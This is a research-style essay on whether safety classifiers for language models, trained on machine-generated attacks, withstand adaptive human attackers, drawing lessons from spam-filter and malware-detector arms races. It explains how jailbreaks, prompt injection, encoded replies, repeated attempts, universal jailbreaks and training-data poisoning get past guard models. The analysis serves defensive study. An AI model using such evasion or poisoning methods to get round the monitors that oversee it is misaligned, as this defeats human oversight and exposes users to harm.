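# Do safety classifiers trained on machine-generated attacks hold up against adaptive human attackers?

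## Guard models, machine-made training attacks and adaptive attackers

A guard model is a classifier that reads a language model's inputs, outputs or both, and flags or blocks harmful ones. Companies that offer language models to the public add guard models because training the main model to refuse is not reliable enough, and people keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Guard models can also screen for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as an email or a web page, are meant to make it act against its user's wishes. Because the guard is separate, a developer can retrain it in response to a new attack without changing the main model.

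Many guard models learn largely from synthetic attacks, which are harmful requests or evasion attempts written by a language model or program. Adaptive human attackers, however, observe what a defence blocks and change tactics in response. Whether training on synthetic attacks prepares a classifier for such people is an empirical question, and developers of spam filters and malware detectors faced a similar question long before language models existed.

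### Position and threshold

An input guard reads the prompt before the main model writes anything. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one, openly released by the company Astroware AI. Blocking at this stage takes little compute, but the guard has to predict from the prompt what the answer would contain. An output guard reads the answer itself. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers used both. Their output guard gives a new score at every token (a word or piece of a word), predicting whether the full answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer once the score passes a set limit.

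Input and output guards each miss some attacks. If a prompt sets up a private code and the model answers in it, the answer can look like nonsense to a guard that checks only the answer. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the input guard to catch attempts to set up such codes. Another option is a guard that reads the prompt and answer together.

A guard flags an input when its score passes a threshold that the developer chooses. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless inputs wrongly flagged, but lets more attacks through. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports figures for a simple classifier that works from the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model. Raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced the share of harmless prompts it flagged from 6.8% to 3.7% and the share of jailbreaks it caught from 71.2% to 59.5%.

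Because attacks are rare, even those low false-positive rates mean that most flagged prompts are harmless. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, 1,000 of which are jailbreaks. At the higher threshold, the guard catches about 595 jailbreaks and also flags about 37,000 harmless prompts. A developer with mostly innocent customers has a strong reason to raise the threshold further, which lets more attacks through. Each study sets its own threshold, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate. One off-the-shelf detector in Fomin's comparison caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless text.

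### Why developers generate their training data, and how

*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) lists three ways to get examples for a guard model: people write and label them, developers select them from real use, or a model generates them. Real examples of violations are scarce, and a newly written company policy has none. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *BARRED*, wanted to test guards for custom rules, such as a ban on disclosing the GPS locations of individual employees. They used a published benchmark with 278 rules, but only two of the rules had at least 20 labelled dialogues with at least one violation among them.

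Labelling also costs money, especially when only a specialist can tell a dangerous answer from a harmless one. Privacy is another problem, because the most realistic attacks are in users' own conversations. Sharma and colleagues collected their harmless text from contractors rather than from production traffic. Older public collections are free, but they were labelled under their builders' rules, which may not match the policy that a new guard has to enforce.

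To generate training data, developers first write a policy in ordinary language that describes what the guard should allow, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what it should block, such as explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. *HaloGuard 1.0* divides its policy into 2,940 subcategories so that every part of it has examples. A language model then writes both allowed and prohibited requests, along with answers if the guard will read outputs. Developers often use a model without the usual refusal training for this step.

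HaloGuard's training relies heavily on harmless examples. For each harmful subcategory, its developers generated harmless examples on the same topic, with the same alarming vocabulary but a different intent, so that the classifier cannot rely on keywords alone. To add variety, they used programs to paraphrase the examples, translate them and wrap them in known jailbreak techniques. They also filtered out failures, such as cases where the generating model refused.

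The labels also need checking, because a model asked for a violation sometimes writes something that isn't one. Mazza and Levi had one model argue for the intended label over several rounds before a panel of judge models. An example entered the training set only if every judge ended up agreeing with the label. Otherwise the generator rewrote the example using the judges' objections, and the program dropped it after a fixed number of failures.

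Generated text has a known weakness. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, freely generated prompts tend to be clean in wording and uniform in style, which inflates measured accuracy and leaves a gap between the training data and what real users type. Mazza and Levi describe a related problem, in which a model left to itself clusters around its most typical outputs. Both teams built their pipelines to force variety. But a developer can only force the kinds of variety that somebody thought of, and an adaptive attacker is looking for the others. (Demanding unanimous judges may even hurt a little, since some of the examples it discards are probably the borderline cases an attacker would like.)

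### Four tests of a guard model

Developers can test a finished guard in four ways, in rising order of difficulty:

1. on held-out examples from the generator that wrote its training data;
2. on examples from another generator;
3. on human attacks collected earlier;
4. against people who are attacking this classifier now.

A defence that succeeds at one level may still fail at the next. The human attacks at level 3 are a static test set, a fixed collection of attacks that people wrote to beat something other than the defence being tested.

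Mazza and Levi tested models on both generated and human-curated examples, though neither set included attempts to evade detection. On a health-advice rule, their best small model, which was fine-tuned on generated examples, scored 99% on the generated set and 89% on the human-curated one. GPT-4.1, which had no such fine-tuning, fell from 97% to 85% on the same two sets, so most of the drop seems to come from the human-curated examples being harder rather than from the small model's familiarity with the generator. On a rule about repeated messages, the fine-tuned model did slightly better on the human-curated set, 96% against 93%. A score on generated examples alone therefore doesn't show whether a model will do better or worse on human-curated ones.

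Fomin tested how well a classifier handles prompts from sources it was not trained on. The study pooled 18 collections of malicious and harmless prompts, some machine-written and some from human attack contests. When the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.996, meaning that a randomly chosen malicious prompt had a 99.6% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. When Fomin held out one whole collection at a time and tested on that, the AUC fell to 0.912. The share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

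The gap may arise partly because a classifier can learn to recognise where a prompt came from. A second classifier identified the source collection correctly 96.6% of the time, and eleven of the collections were either entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so knowing the source was enough to classify their prompts. Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause the gap, since deleting the ones the study had found hardly changed the score. Fomin also warns that a classifier that does well on unseen collections may still fail against attacks designed to evade it.

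Much of the evidence that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones comes from programs that adapt automatically. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their goal. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack on each of several defences. On one small open model, the average success rate across defences was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On another, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports smaller absolute increases for some defences. Against one of them, adaptation raised the success rate on GPT-4o-mini from 2.6% to 6.4%, so most attacks still failed.

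Defences do worse when the attacker is skilled and has a large budget. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to 12 published defences of several kinds. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

All of these percentages depend on how an attack's success is judged. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored attacks that translate a request into a rarely used language. The success rate was 96.0% under a crude check for refusal phrases, but 2.7% under a judge model that looked for specific, convincing answers. In many cases the target model had only translated the request back into English.

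### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Attackers can try more than once. If each attempt gets through with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a guard blocks 99% of attempts, p is 0.01. The chance that it blocks 100 attempts in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that it fails at least once is 63%. The attacker's chance of getting through at least once reaches 50% after 69 attempts and 95% after about 300. If the guard blocks 99.9% of attempts, that chance reaches 63% after 1,000 attempts, which an attacker with a script could make in an afternoon.

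Real attempts are not independent, so success over many tries can be more or less likely than the formula predicts. First, some requests are much harder to get through than others. Suppose half of all harmful requests succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 1%, but after 100 tries per request only 43% have succeeded, and the figure can never pass 50%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this kind of variation in jailbreak data on 159 harmful prompts. The formula held for each individual prompt, but for most models the average success rate over all prompts rose far more slowly because a few prompts were very hard to get through.

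In practice, repeated attempts succeed much less often than they would if each attempt were independent. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the safety document published with the model) describes an automated attacker that made 200 prompt-injection attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, with a detector switched on. Of all attempts, 2.05% succeeded. Independence would predict at least one success in about 98% of scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in only 18 of the 40 (45%). Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports a smaller gap for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Single attempts succeeded 3.1% of the time, which predicts a 38% chance of at least one success within 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 20.0%.

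However, an attacker who learns from each block raises p with further attempts, and the formula then understates the attacker's chance of success. The attacker in the Fable 5.1 test didn't learn this way, because it had trained on earlier Claude models and ran unchanged during the test. Resending identical text teaches an attacker little about an input guard, which will normally give it the same score. But an output guard gets new text each time, because the main model draws its answers partly at random. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model. With one answer per request, their judge model counted no successes. With 100 answers each, it counted at least one success for half of the requests, though some of the answers were incoherent, and judging many answers gives the judge more chances to be wrong. Repeated attempts also give the defender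 a chance to notice the failures and close the account.

Somebody who wants help with a long and dangerous project needs many answers. If each of ten questions independently has a 63% chance of being answered within 100 attempts, the chance of getting all ten answers is about 1%. A universal jailbreak removes that protection because it is one prompting strategy that works on most harmful requests in a domain. The attacker only has to find it once and can then share it. Sharma and colleagues made universal jailbreaks their main target because a novice needs reliable and detailed answers at most steps, which a single lucky answer seldom provides.

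A long run of failed attacks is also weaker evidence than it looks. If 6,000 independent attempts all fail, the standard calculation puts the chance of success per attempt below about 0.05% with 95% confidence, but only for similar attempts. Discussing a run of 6,000 failed prompt injections, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) argued that it guaranteed nothing against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

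### Drift, and when to retrain

The traffic a guard receives also changes over time. This is one form of concept drift, which *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines as a change in the joint distribution of inputs X and their correct labels y, so that P_t(X, y) ≠ P_{t+1}(X, y). Since P(X, y) = P(X) × P(y | X), drift can come from either factor. P(X) changes when users take up a new topic. P(y | X) changes when the same text deserves a different label, for instance after the developer rewrites the policy.

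Lu and colleagues note that some researchers call a change in P(X) alone "virtual" drift, because the true boundary between the classes hasn't moved. The name makes this drift sound a bit too harmless for a guard model, which may miss an old request in a new disguise even though the correct label is the same.

Adversarial drift is concept drift caused by attackers trying to evade a classifier. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, distinguish it by three features: only the malicious examples change, the change depends on the classifier in use, and it is intended to defeat that classifier. Retraining is an imperfect fix because attackers then target the new classifier, which helps shape the next drift. Sethi and Kantardzic also describe a worst case in which attackers imitate harmless data so well that retraining on the same features cannot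 separate malicious examples from harmless ones.

The drift is also hard to detect. A common method raises an alarm when the classifier's error rate climbs, but measuring that rate requires correct labels for recent traffic. The guard classifies a successful jailbreak as harmless, so the attack won't be labeled correctly unless someone reports it or finds it by sampling unflagged conversations.

A retraining regime is a developer's rule for when to retrain a classifier, on what data and with whose labels. The simplest regime is to train the classifier once and never update it. Attackers can then probe the same classifier for as long as they want, and any attack they find keeps working.

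Retraining a guard model regularly on recent labelled traffic, say every month, copes well with ordinary drift, but attackers can exploit any weakness they find until the next update. If the developer uses the guard's own verdicts as labels, every attack it missed enters the training data labelled as harmless, and this error can go unnoticed.

After observing an attack, some developers retrain their guard model on examples of it, and often on generated variants too. Sethi and Kantardzic argue that any practical system needs such reactive measures, because making a classifier harder to evade only delays the first successful attack. Recovery is faster the sooner somebody notices the attack, and retraining helps more if the guard learns to recognize the attack's whole family rather than just the wording of the examples.

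The most ambitious approach is to retrain continuously on newly generated attacks, in the hope that the classifier sees a tactic before a human attacker uses it. HaloGuard's developers describe a version in which automated red teaming (authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses) runs constantly and supplies new examples. This approach is limited by the variety of attacks the generator produces. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* found that training on generated attacks stays brittle when those attacks cover too few strategies.

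Machine attackers are getting stronger, which should help. OpenAI trained one, GPT-Red, by self-play, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. In OpenAI's tests with instructions hidden in emails, files and web pages, the average failure rate was 3.77%. The two tests pose different problems, so the gap between these rates does not measure how much GPT-Red misses. A failure rate near zero against a developer's own attacking model could mean either that the defence has become strong or that the attacking model has stopped finding new kinds of attack.

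## Spam filters and the senders who rewrote their messages

In the early 2000s, spam senders could open accounts with a large mail provider and test their messages against its filter before sending them in bulk. Providers responded by collecting more examples and retraining more often. Researchers archived the spam, so there is a record of this contest covering more than a decade. The filters learned mostly from real mail, but researchers also trained some on machine-generated attacks or designed them to counter attacks nobody had yet sent.

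### Scoring a message word by word

Many filters used naive Bayes, a method that counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, and treats the words as independent of one another. The score is a sum, which Lowd and Meek set out in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005):

log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Each word then adds a positive weight if it is more common in spam, or a negative one if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

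A sender can lower the total by disguising words that have positive weights, for instance by replacing a letter in "Viagra" with a symbol. Or the sender can leave the advertisement alone and add words that have negative weights, which Lowd and Meek call a good-word attack.

In an invented example, a filter blocks any message that scores above 0, and an advertisement for pills scores +6. The word "meeting" appears in 4% of spam and 6% of legitimate mail, so its weight is ln(4/6), or about −0.4. If the sender adds fifteen words with that weight, the score falls by 15 × 0.4 = 6, to 0, and the advertisement gets through.

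Suppose the developer then retrains on newer mail, in which 10% of spam contains all fifteen words. Each word still appears in 4% of the other spam, so its frequency in all spam rises to 10% + (0.9 × 4%) = 13.6%. If legitimate mail hasn't changed, the new weight is ln(13.6/6), or about +0.8. The fifteen words now add about 12 points, and the padded advertisement scores about +18. Retraining would have defeated the attack even if only about 2% of spam had contained the words, because their weights would have risen to roughly zero and the advertisement would have scored about +6 again.

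But retraining makes the filter more likely to block legitimate messages. If a legitimate message contains five of these words, they used to subtract 2 from its score and now add about 4. The sender can also look for fifteen other words.

### The price of a good-word attack

Lowd and Meek measured how many words a sender would need to get spam past a filter. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages from before May 2004 that volunteers at Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service, had labelled as spam or legitimate, and tested the filters on 10,000 messages from the first days of May. One filter used naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy, a form of logistic regression that adjusts all the word weights together to separate the two classes. Lowd and Meek set both thresholds at a false-positive rate of 10%, which is high, but they attributed some of it to volunteers' labelling errors.

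A sender with no access to the filter has to guess. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because so much spam already contained them. Words that are common in ordinary English did help, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them to get half of the blocked spam through. Words that are common in ordinary English and rare in spam worked far better. Senders who could submit test messages and see which ones the filter blocked needed fewer words still:

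| Sender's method | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess from public text | 112 words, no test messages | 149 words, no test messages |
| Quick search with test messages | 59 words, 3,083 test messages | 20 words, 4,262 test messages |
| Search for the strongest words | 29 words, 61,982 test messages | 9 words, 68,987 test messages |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, but it was much easier to beat with test messages because it gave some words very large weights. Accuracy on unaltered mail was therefore a poor guide to robustness. When Lowd and Meek trained a version with smaller weights, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

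Whether nearly 70,000 test messages is too many depends on what the sender gains. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 would be reasonable for a word list that gets 10 million messages delivered, but that even 10,000 might be too many against a filter that protects 1,000 accounts.

Lowd and Meek then tested retraining. A program added words to each spam message, chosen at random from a list of 1,000, until the message got through or had 100 extra words. They put half of the test messages, with the spam altered in this way, into the training data and kept the other half for testing. They duplicated the added messages so that 5,000 new examples would have an effect alongside 500,000 old ones.

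Before retraining, the attacks reduced the amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked by 63% or 87%, depending on the word list, and the amount that the maximum entropy filter blocked by more than 99%. After retraining, both filters blocked almost exactly as much of the attacked spam as they had of ordinary spam before the attacks. The largest remaining loss was 0.15%.

The retrained filter recovered almost completely, but the test was easy. The training and test attacks used the same word lists, so the filter was tested on held-out examples from a single generator, which is the easiest of the four tests of a guard model. The simulated sender also had no chance to search for new words that would get past the retrained filter. Lowd and Meek acknowledge that they "assume (and hope!)" developers can retrain faster than spammers can find new word lists, and their remedy depends on this.

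### Filters that expect a reply

Retraining in this way happens only after an attack. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) tried to build the response into the filter beforehand by treating filtering as a game between a classifier and a sender.

In their game, the sender gains value when a spam message gets through and loses some for every change to it. The sender's best move is to find the changes that bring the message's score under the threshold with the smallest loss, and to make them only if that loss is less than the value of a delivery. In the experiments, a delivered message was worth 20 units and each added word subtracted 1, which allowed for about 20 extra words.

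The filter then reasons backwards. When a message x′ arrives that looks legitimate, the filter considers every spam message x that the sender would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over all x for which A(x) = x′

Here A(x) is what the sender would send in place of x. A message that sits just under the threshold because of a few harmless words could be the easiest disguise for many spam messages, so its total is high and the filter blocks it. A message far below the threshold is less suspicious, because a sender trying to add as few words as possible would have stopped earlier.

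Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. Ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages, and all 481 once the sender added words. The filter that expected the additions missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the sender swapped words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one missed 164.

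These results rest on strong assumptions. Each side knows the other's costs, and the sender knows the original filter's exact weights but believes that nobody has adjusted it. The filter assumes that the sender always makes the lowest-cost change and that nobody has tampered with the training mail. Lowd and Meek called the assumptions about the sender unrealistic. The formula also implies that a sender could escape by adding a few more harmless words than necessary. The result would no longer be the lowest-cost disguise for any message, so the filter would not add the extra suspicion.

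Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, and the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Once senders had used a set of harmless words, those words became evidence of spam, so senders dropped them. Then the words looked harmless again, and senders went back to them. The cycle depended on the model in each round learning only from that round's mail.

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, gave the sender more information. In their game the developer commits to a filter first, and the sender sees the finished filter before rewriting anything. The developer therefore looks for the weights that will do best after the sender's reply. For a filter with a vector of weights w, the best reply shifts each message by τw, where τ is a negative number that depends on what the sender gains and pays. The message's score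 changes by

τ‖w‖².

A sender gains more from the same amount of rewriting when the filter's weights are larger. This fits what Lowd and Meek saw in their maximum entropy filter, and it gives developers who expect senders to adapt a reason to keep the weights small.

Brückner and Scheffer tested their filters on later mail, so their experiment shows more about how filters decay than a random split would. They sorted four collections by date, trained each filter on 400 of the oldest 4,000 messages, and never updated it. They divided the remaining mail, which covered up to seven years, into 20 successive periods per collection, giving 80 comparisons between any two filters. Their best game-based filter did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 57 of these and significantly worse in 5.

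The game-based filters had only a small advantage on a collection that covered a few months, where the mail had little time to change. The advantage also shrank as the training set grew, so a developer with plenty of examples would gain less from modelling the sender. The experiment did not include the obvious alternative, an ordinary filter retrained every month. The people who wrote this spam were also trying to beat the filters of their day and had never seen the ones in the experiment. The results show that the game-based filters held up better as spam changed, but they do not show that these filters resist a sender who is trying to beat them in particular.

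Assuming too hostile a sender also made the filter worse. One version was built for a sender who wants to do the filter as much harm as possible, but real spammers want to sell things. That version beat the best one in 9 comparisons and lost in 48. The order of moves seems to have mattered less. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) covers games in which both sides choose without seeing the other's choice, which is closer to the position of a provider that keeps its filter secret. In the 2011 tests, an earlier filter built on that idea was nearly level with the best one, with 14 wins and 16 losses.

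### Which tricks died out

Unlike simulated senders, real ones don't always adapt. In 2006 Pu and Webb published a study of how the tricks in real spam had changed. They used SpamAssassin, an open-source filter that tests messages for particular features, and tracked how often each test matched archived spam from month to month. Irwin and Friedman, who repeated the study in *Spam Construction Trends* (2008), report that of the 495 tests in the original study, 48% detected a feature that died out or nearly did, 13% detected one that persisted to the end of the period, and 39% showed an irregular or mixed pattern.

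In their own collection of 169,274 spam messages, Irwin and Friedman found 51% of the tests extinct, 31% persisting and 18% irregular. We shouldn't read much into the differences from Pu and Webb's results, because the two studies used different versions of SpamAssassin and different rules for sorting the tests into groups. Pu and Webb hadn't published their rules, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own. Still, both studies put about half of the tests in the extinct group.

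To find out whether filters caused the extinctions, Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six releases of SpamAssassin, dated from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages collected between 1998 and 2010 (*Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, 2010). One of Pu and Webb's examples, the use of web-page code to hide words from filters, spread in 2003 and then slowly faded, and SpamAssassin added tests for it in 2004. Calais Guerra and colleagues take this as support for the view that detection drove the trick out. But the decline began at the end of 2003, months before SpamAssassin added its tests, so if filters started the decline, they must have been other filters.

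By contrast, the use of illegal characters in subject lines dipped after SpamAssassin began to detect them in 2003, then rose, and fell again only after 2008. Senders can evidently keep using a trick for years after a widely used filter starts detecting it. SpamAssassin adds up points from many tests, so a single match usually isn't enough to block a message. Hotmail's developers also saw senders quickly abandon an encoding trick that was easy to detect, while a word-splitting trick that had many variants became more common.

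Some spam features lasted even though the test for them was public. jmason.ie's *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005) describes a test for one format of the marker that separates the parts of an email. The test matched 17.5% of a large spam collection from January 2004 to May 2005 and no legitimate mail. The marker probably comes from the sender's bulk-mailing software, and a sender who buys the software may not know it is there.

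As a group, the tests introduced in each release except the newest matched less and less spam after the release date. The version from January 2007 matched more features than any other release in over 65% of the spam from 2006, but in under 30% of the spam from 2007. Part of that drop would have happened even if no sender had reacted, because the developers had 2006's spam to work from when they wrote the release. The figures are therefore stronger evidence that spam changed than that the filter caused the change.

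Old spam also never fully disappeared. In 2010 the newest filter release was the best match for 60% of spam, and older releases were better for the rest. Calais Guerra and colleagues suggest that some senders were using outdated software, and that others had returned to the tactics of 2006 because the newest release, which had removed 253 tests and added only 92, detected them poorly. If this explanation is right, the cycle in Dalvi and colleagues' simulation also occurred in real mail, which is a reason to keep old attacks in a guard model's training data long after they seem to have disappeared.

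### Poisoning the training mail

A provider that retrains its filter on incoming mail also gives senders some control over the next version. By 2006, people working to stop spam were already arguing about how serious this was. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes an earlier test in which a poisoned filter marked too many messages as spam. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues then measured the damage in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008).

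They attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter periodically, perhaps every week, on all the mail it receives. The attacker sends messages filled with tens of thousands of ordinary words. Whoever labels the mail marks these messages, correctly, as spam, and retraining then raises the spam score of every word in them. The attacker is deliberately causing the side effect described in the worked example. The aim may be to make users so tired of losing real mail that they switch the filter off.

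When attack messages made up 1% of the training mail (101 messages added to about 10,000), the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. The attack messages were very long, so they made up far more than 1% of the text. At 2% of messages, the attack contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail. Limiting how much any single message could contribute to training would presumably have made the filter much harder to poison.

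In a second attack, the attacker tried to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by sending 300 messages containing words that email was likely to include. Guessing 30% of the words correctly was enough to change how the filter classified 60% of the targeted emails.

Nelson and colleagues tested a defence that trains a small filter with and without each new message, and discards the message if including it lowers accuracy too much. The defence caught all the dictionary-style attack messages and discarded none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the targeted attack because that attack affects only an email that has not yet arrived. Another defence adjusted the filter's thresholds after each retraining. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but the filter marked nearly all spam as "unsure".

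The labels were correct, so more careful labelling would not have stopped this. The same could in principle happen to a guard model. If someone sent thousands of plainly prohibited requests padded with, say, the everyday vocabulary of nurses, a developer who carelessly retrained on them might end up with a guard that blocks ordinary requests from nurses. The effect would probably be weaker than in SpamBayes, because modern classifiers process words in context. Training on harmless examples with the same vocabulary, as HaloGuard's developers do, should weaken it further.

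### Who reports the misses

Frequent retraining worked for spam largely because labels were easy to collect. Microsoft trained its first filter on mail that 20 people had sorted by hand, then didn't update it for months. By 2007, Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message. Lowd and Meek note that users mislabel mail by accident, out of malice, or because they disagree about what spam is. But the volunteers supplied a great many labels, which covered the messages the filter had let through as well as those it had caught.

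Guard models have no equivalent of the button for reporting spam. Spam that gets past a filter reaches its victim, who may report it, but the person who sees a successful jailbreak is usually the attacker, who rarely does. Prompt injection is closer to spam because the user is the victim, although the user may never notice. The developer may therefore end up with only a handful of confirmed jailbreaks. Lowd and Meek's filters had 5,000 fresh labelled messages to recover with, so their result is weak evidence about whether a guard could recover with so few examples.

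Spammers also have to send many copies of a message, and each copy is another chance for someone to report them. In the worked example, the harmless words stopped helping spammers once they appeared in about 2% of spam. Someone who needs ten answers about a dangerous pathogen will never account for 2% of a provider's traffic. The analogy holds better for jailbreaks that spread on public forums, because the provider sees hundreds of people paste the same text.

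Mistakes also have different consequences for spam filters and safety classifiers. Dalvi and colleagues treated blocking a legitimate email as 10, 100 or 1,000 times as bad as letting a spam message through, which is reasonable when the worst outcome of a miss is an unwanted advertisement. Users can be happy with a filter that lets some spam through every day. For a safety classifier meant to block help with weapons, one miss may matter more than many wrongly blocked questions, and a week's delay before retraining could be too long.

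Guard developers have a tool that the spam researchers lacked, a language model that can vary a confirmed jailbreak's wording, language and format. Lowd and Meek's program could only add words from a list. The extra variants could make up for some of the missing reports.

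## Malware detectors tested on later years' malware

Brückner and Scheffer sorted their spam by date and tested each filter on mail that arrived after the training mail. Many researchers who built malware detectors, which classify programs as malicious or harmless, did not do this, and their published scores were far too high. Like spam filters, malware detectors get worse as their opponents change what they write. Researchers have since measured how quickly detectors decline and how many new labels it takes to slow the decline. One team trained detectors on malware that a program had altered to evade them, which closely resembles training a guard model on synthetic attacks.

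### Why random splits flatter a detector

The usual way to test a classifier is to shuffle the examples, train on most of them and test on the rest. But malware comes in families of closely related programs, and after a shuffle most large families have members in both the training set and the test set, so much of the test malware is closely related to programs the detector was trained on. In real use, the detector also has to classify malware from families that didn't exist when its developers trained it.

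Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much difference this makes. They collected 129,728 Android apps from January 2014 to December 2016. About 10% were malware, close to their estimate of the share among apps in circulation. They then re-tested two published detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. DREBIN uses features such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid uses the pattern of calls between functions. They scored the detectors by F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of malware caught with the share of flagged apps that are malware, and is low if either share is low.

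On shuffled data, DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016, DREBIN scored 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32. They proposed three rules for a realistic test:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. The malware and the harmless apps in each test period must come from the same dates.
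3. The share of malware in the test must match the share in real use.

If the harmless apps and the malware come from different periods, a detector can learn to recognise an app's age. For example, when the harmless apps are newer, any feature that only recent apps use separates the two classes, even if it is unrelated to malice. With mismatched dates, MaMaDroid scored 0.65, about twice its score under all three rules. Fomin's jailbreak collections had a similar problem, because a classifier could identify which collection a prompt came from.

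F1 depends on the share of test apps that are malware. One version of MaMaDroid, trained mostly on malware, scored 0.30 when 10% of the test apps were malware and 0.96 when 90% were. It caught the same share of the malware both times, but the second test contained few harmless apps for it to flag by mistake. MaMaDroid's developers had reported scores of up to 0.99 on a test in which 86% of the apps were malware.

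Even the realistic scores may be a little too high. Pendlebury and colleagues labeled apps using VirusTotal, which scans files with about 70 antivirus products. They counted an app as harmless if no product flagged it and as malware if at least four did. They left out the apps in between, about 13% of the repository they drew on, which are presumably harder to classify.

### The area-under-time measure

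A single score for two years of test data hides when the detector failed. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore computed the score separately for each month and summarised the series with a measure they called area under time:

AUT(f, N) = [1 / (N − 1)] × Σ [f(x_k) + f(x_{k+1})] / 2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1

Here f(x_k) is the score in test period k, and N is the number of periods. The formula averages the scores for each pair of neighbouring months and then averages the results, so the first and last months count half as much as the others.

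In a hypothetical example, a detector's F1 over five months is 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30. Averaging each pair of neighbouring months gives 0.85, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.35, and the mean of those four values is the AUT, 0.60. A detector that scored 0.60 every month would have the same AUT. A developer who retrains every two months should prefer the first detector, while a developer who can't retrain might prefer the steady one. AUT is useful for ranking detectors over a fixed period, but a developer choosing a retraining schedule also needs the monthly scores.

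Over the 24 test months, the AUT was 0.64 for a neural network using DREBIN's features, 0.58 for DREBIN and 0.32 for MaMaDroid. DREBIN beat the neural network for the first few months and then fell behind, although the two had looked about equally good on shuffled data. Pendlebury and colleagues also used AUT to average the share of malware caught each month, which was 53% for the neural network, 48% for DREBIN and 20% for MaMaDroid.

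Much of the decline can come early. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a detector on one year of apps from a different collection, and its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months.

### Retraining, selective labelling and declining to decide

Pendlebury and colleagues compared three ways to slow the decline. A developer can label every new app each month and retrain on all of them. To save labour, the developer can label only the apps the detector is least certain about, which is a form of active learning. Or the developer can leave the detector alone but let it decline to decide on doubtful apps, which then wait in quarantine for a person to check. The scores below are AUT for F1 over the 24 months:

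| Remedy | Apps people must check | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Label the least certain 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Label the least certain 5% | 3,589 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Label the least certain 10% | 7,189 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Label everything | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Decline to decide | 10,283 (DREBIN), 3,595 (MaMaDroid) | 0.72 | 0.28 |

Labelling 1% of the apps, or about 30 a month, gave DREBIN more than half of the improvement it got from labelling all of them. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, labelling the 1% (709 apps) would take about nine days, and labelling all 71,988 would take about 900 days, which is longer than the test period.

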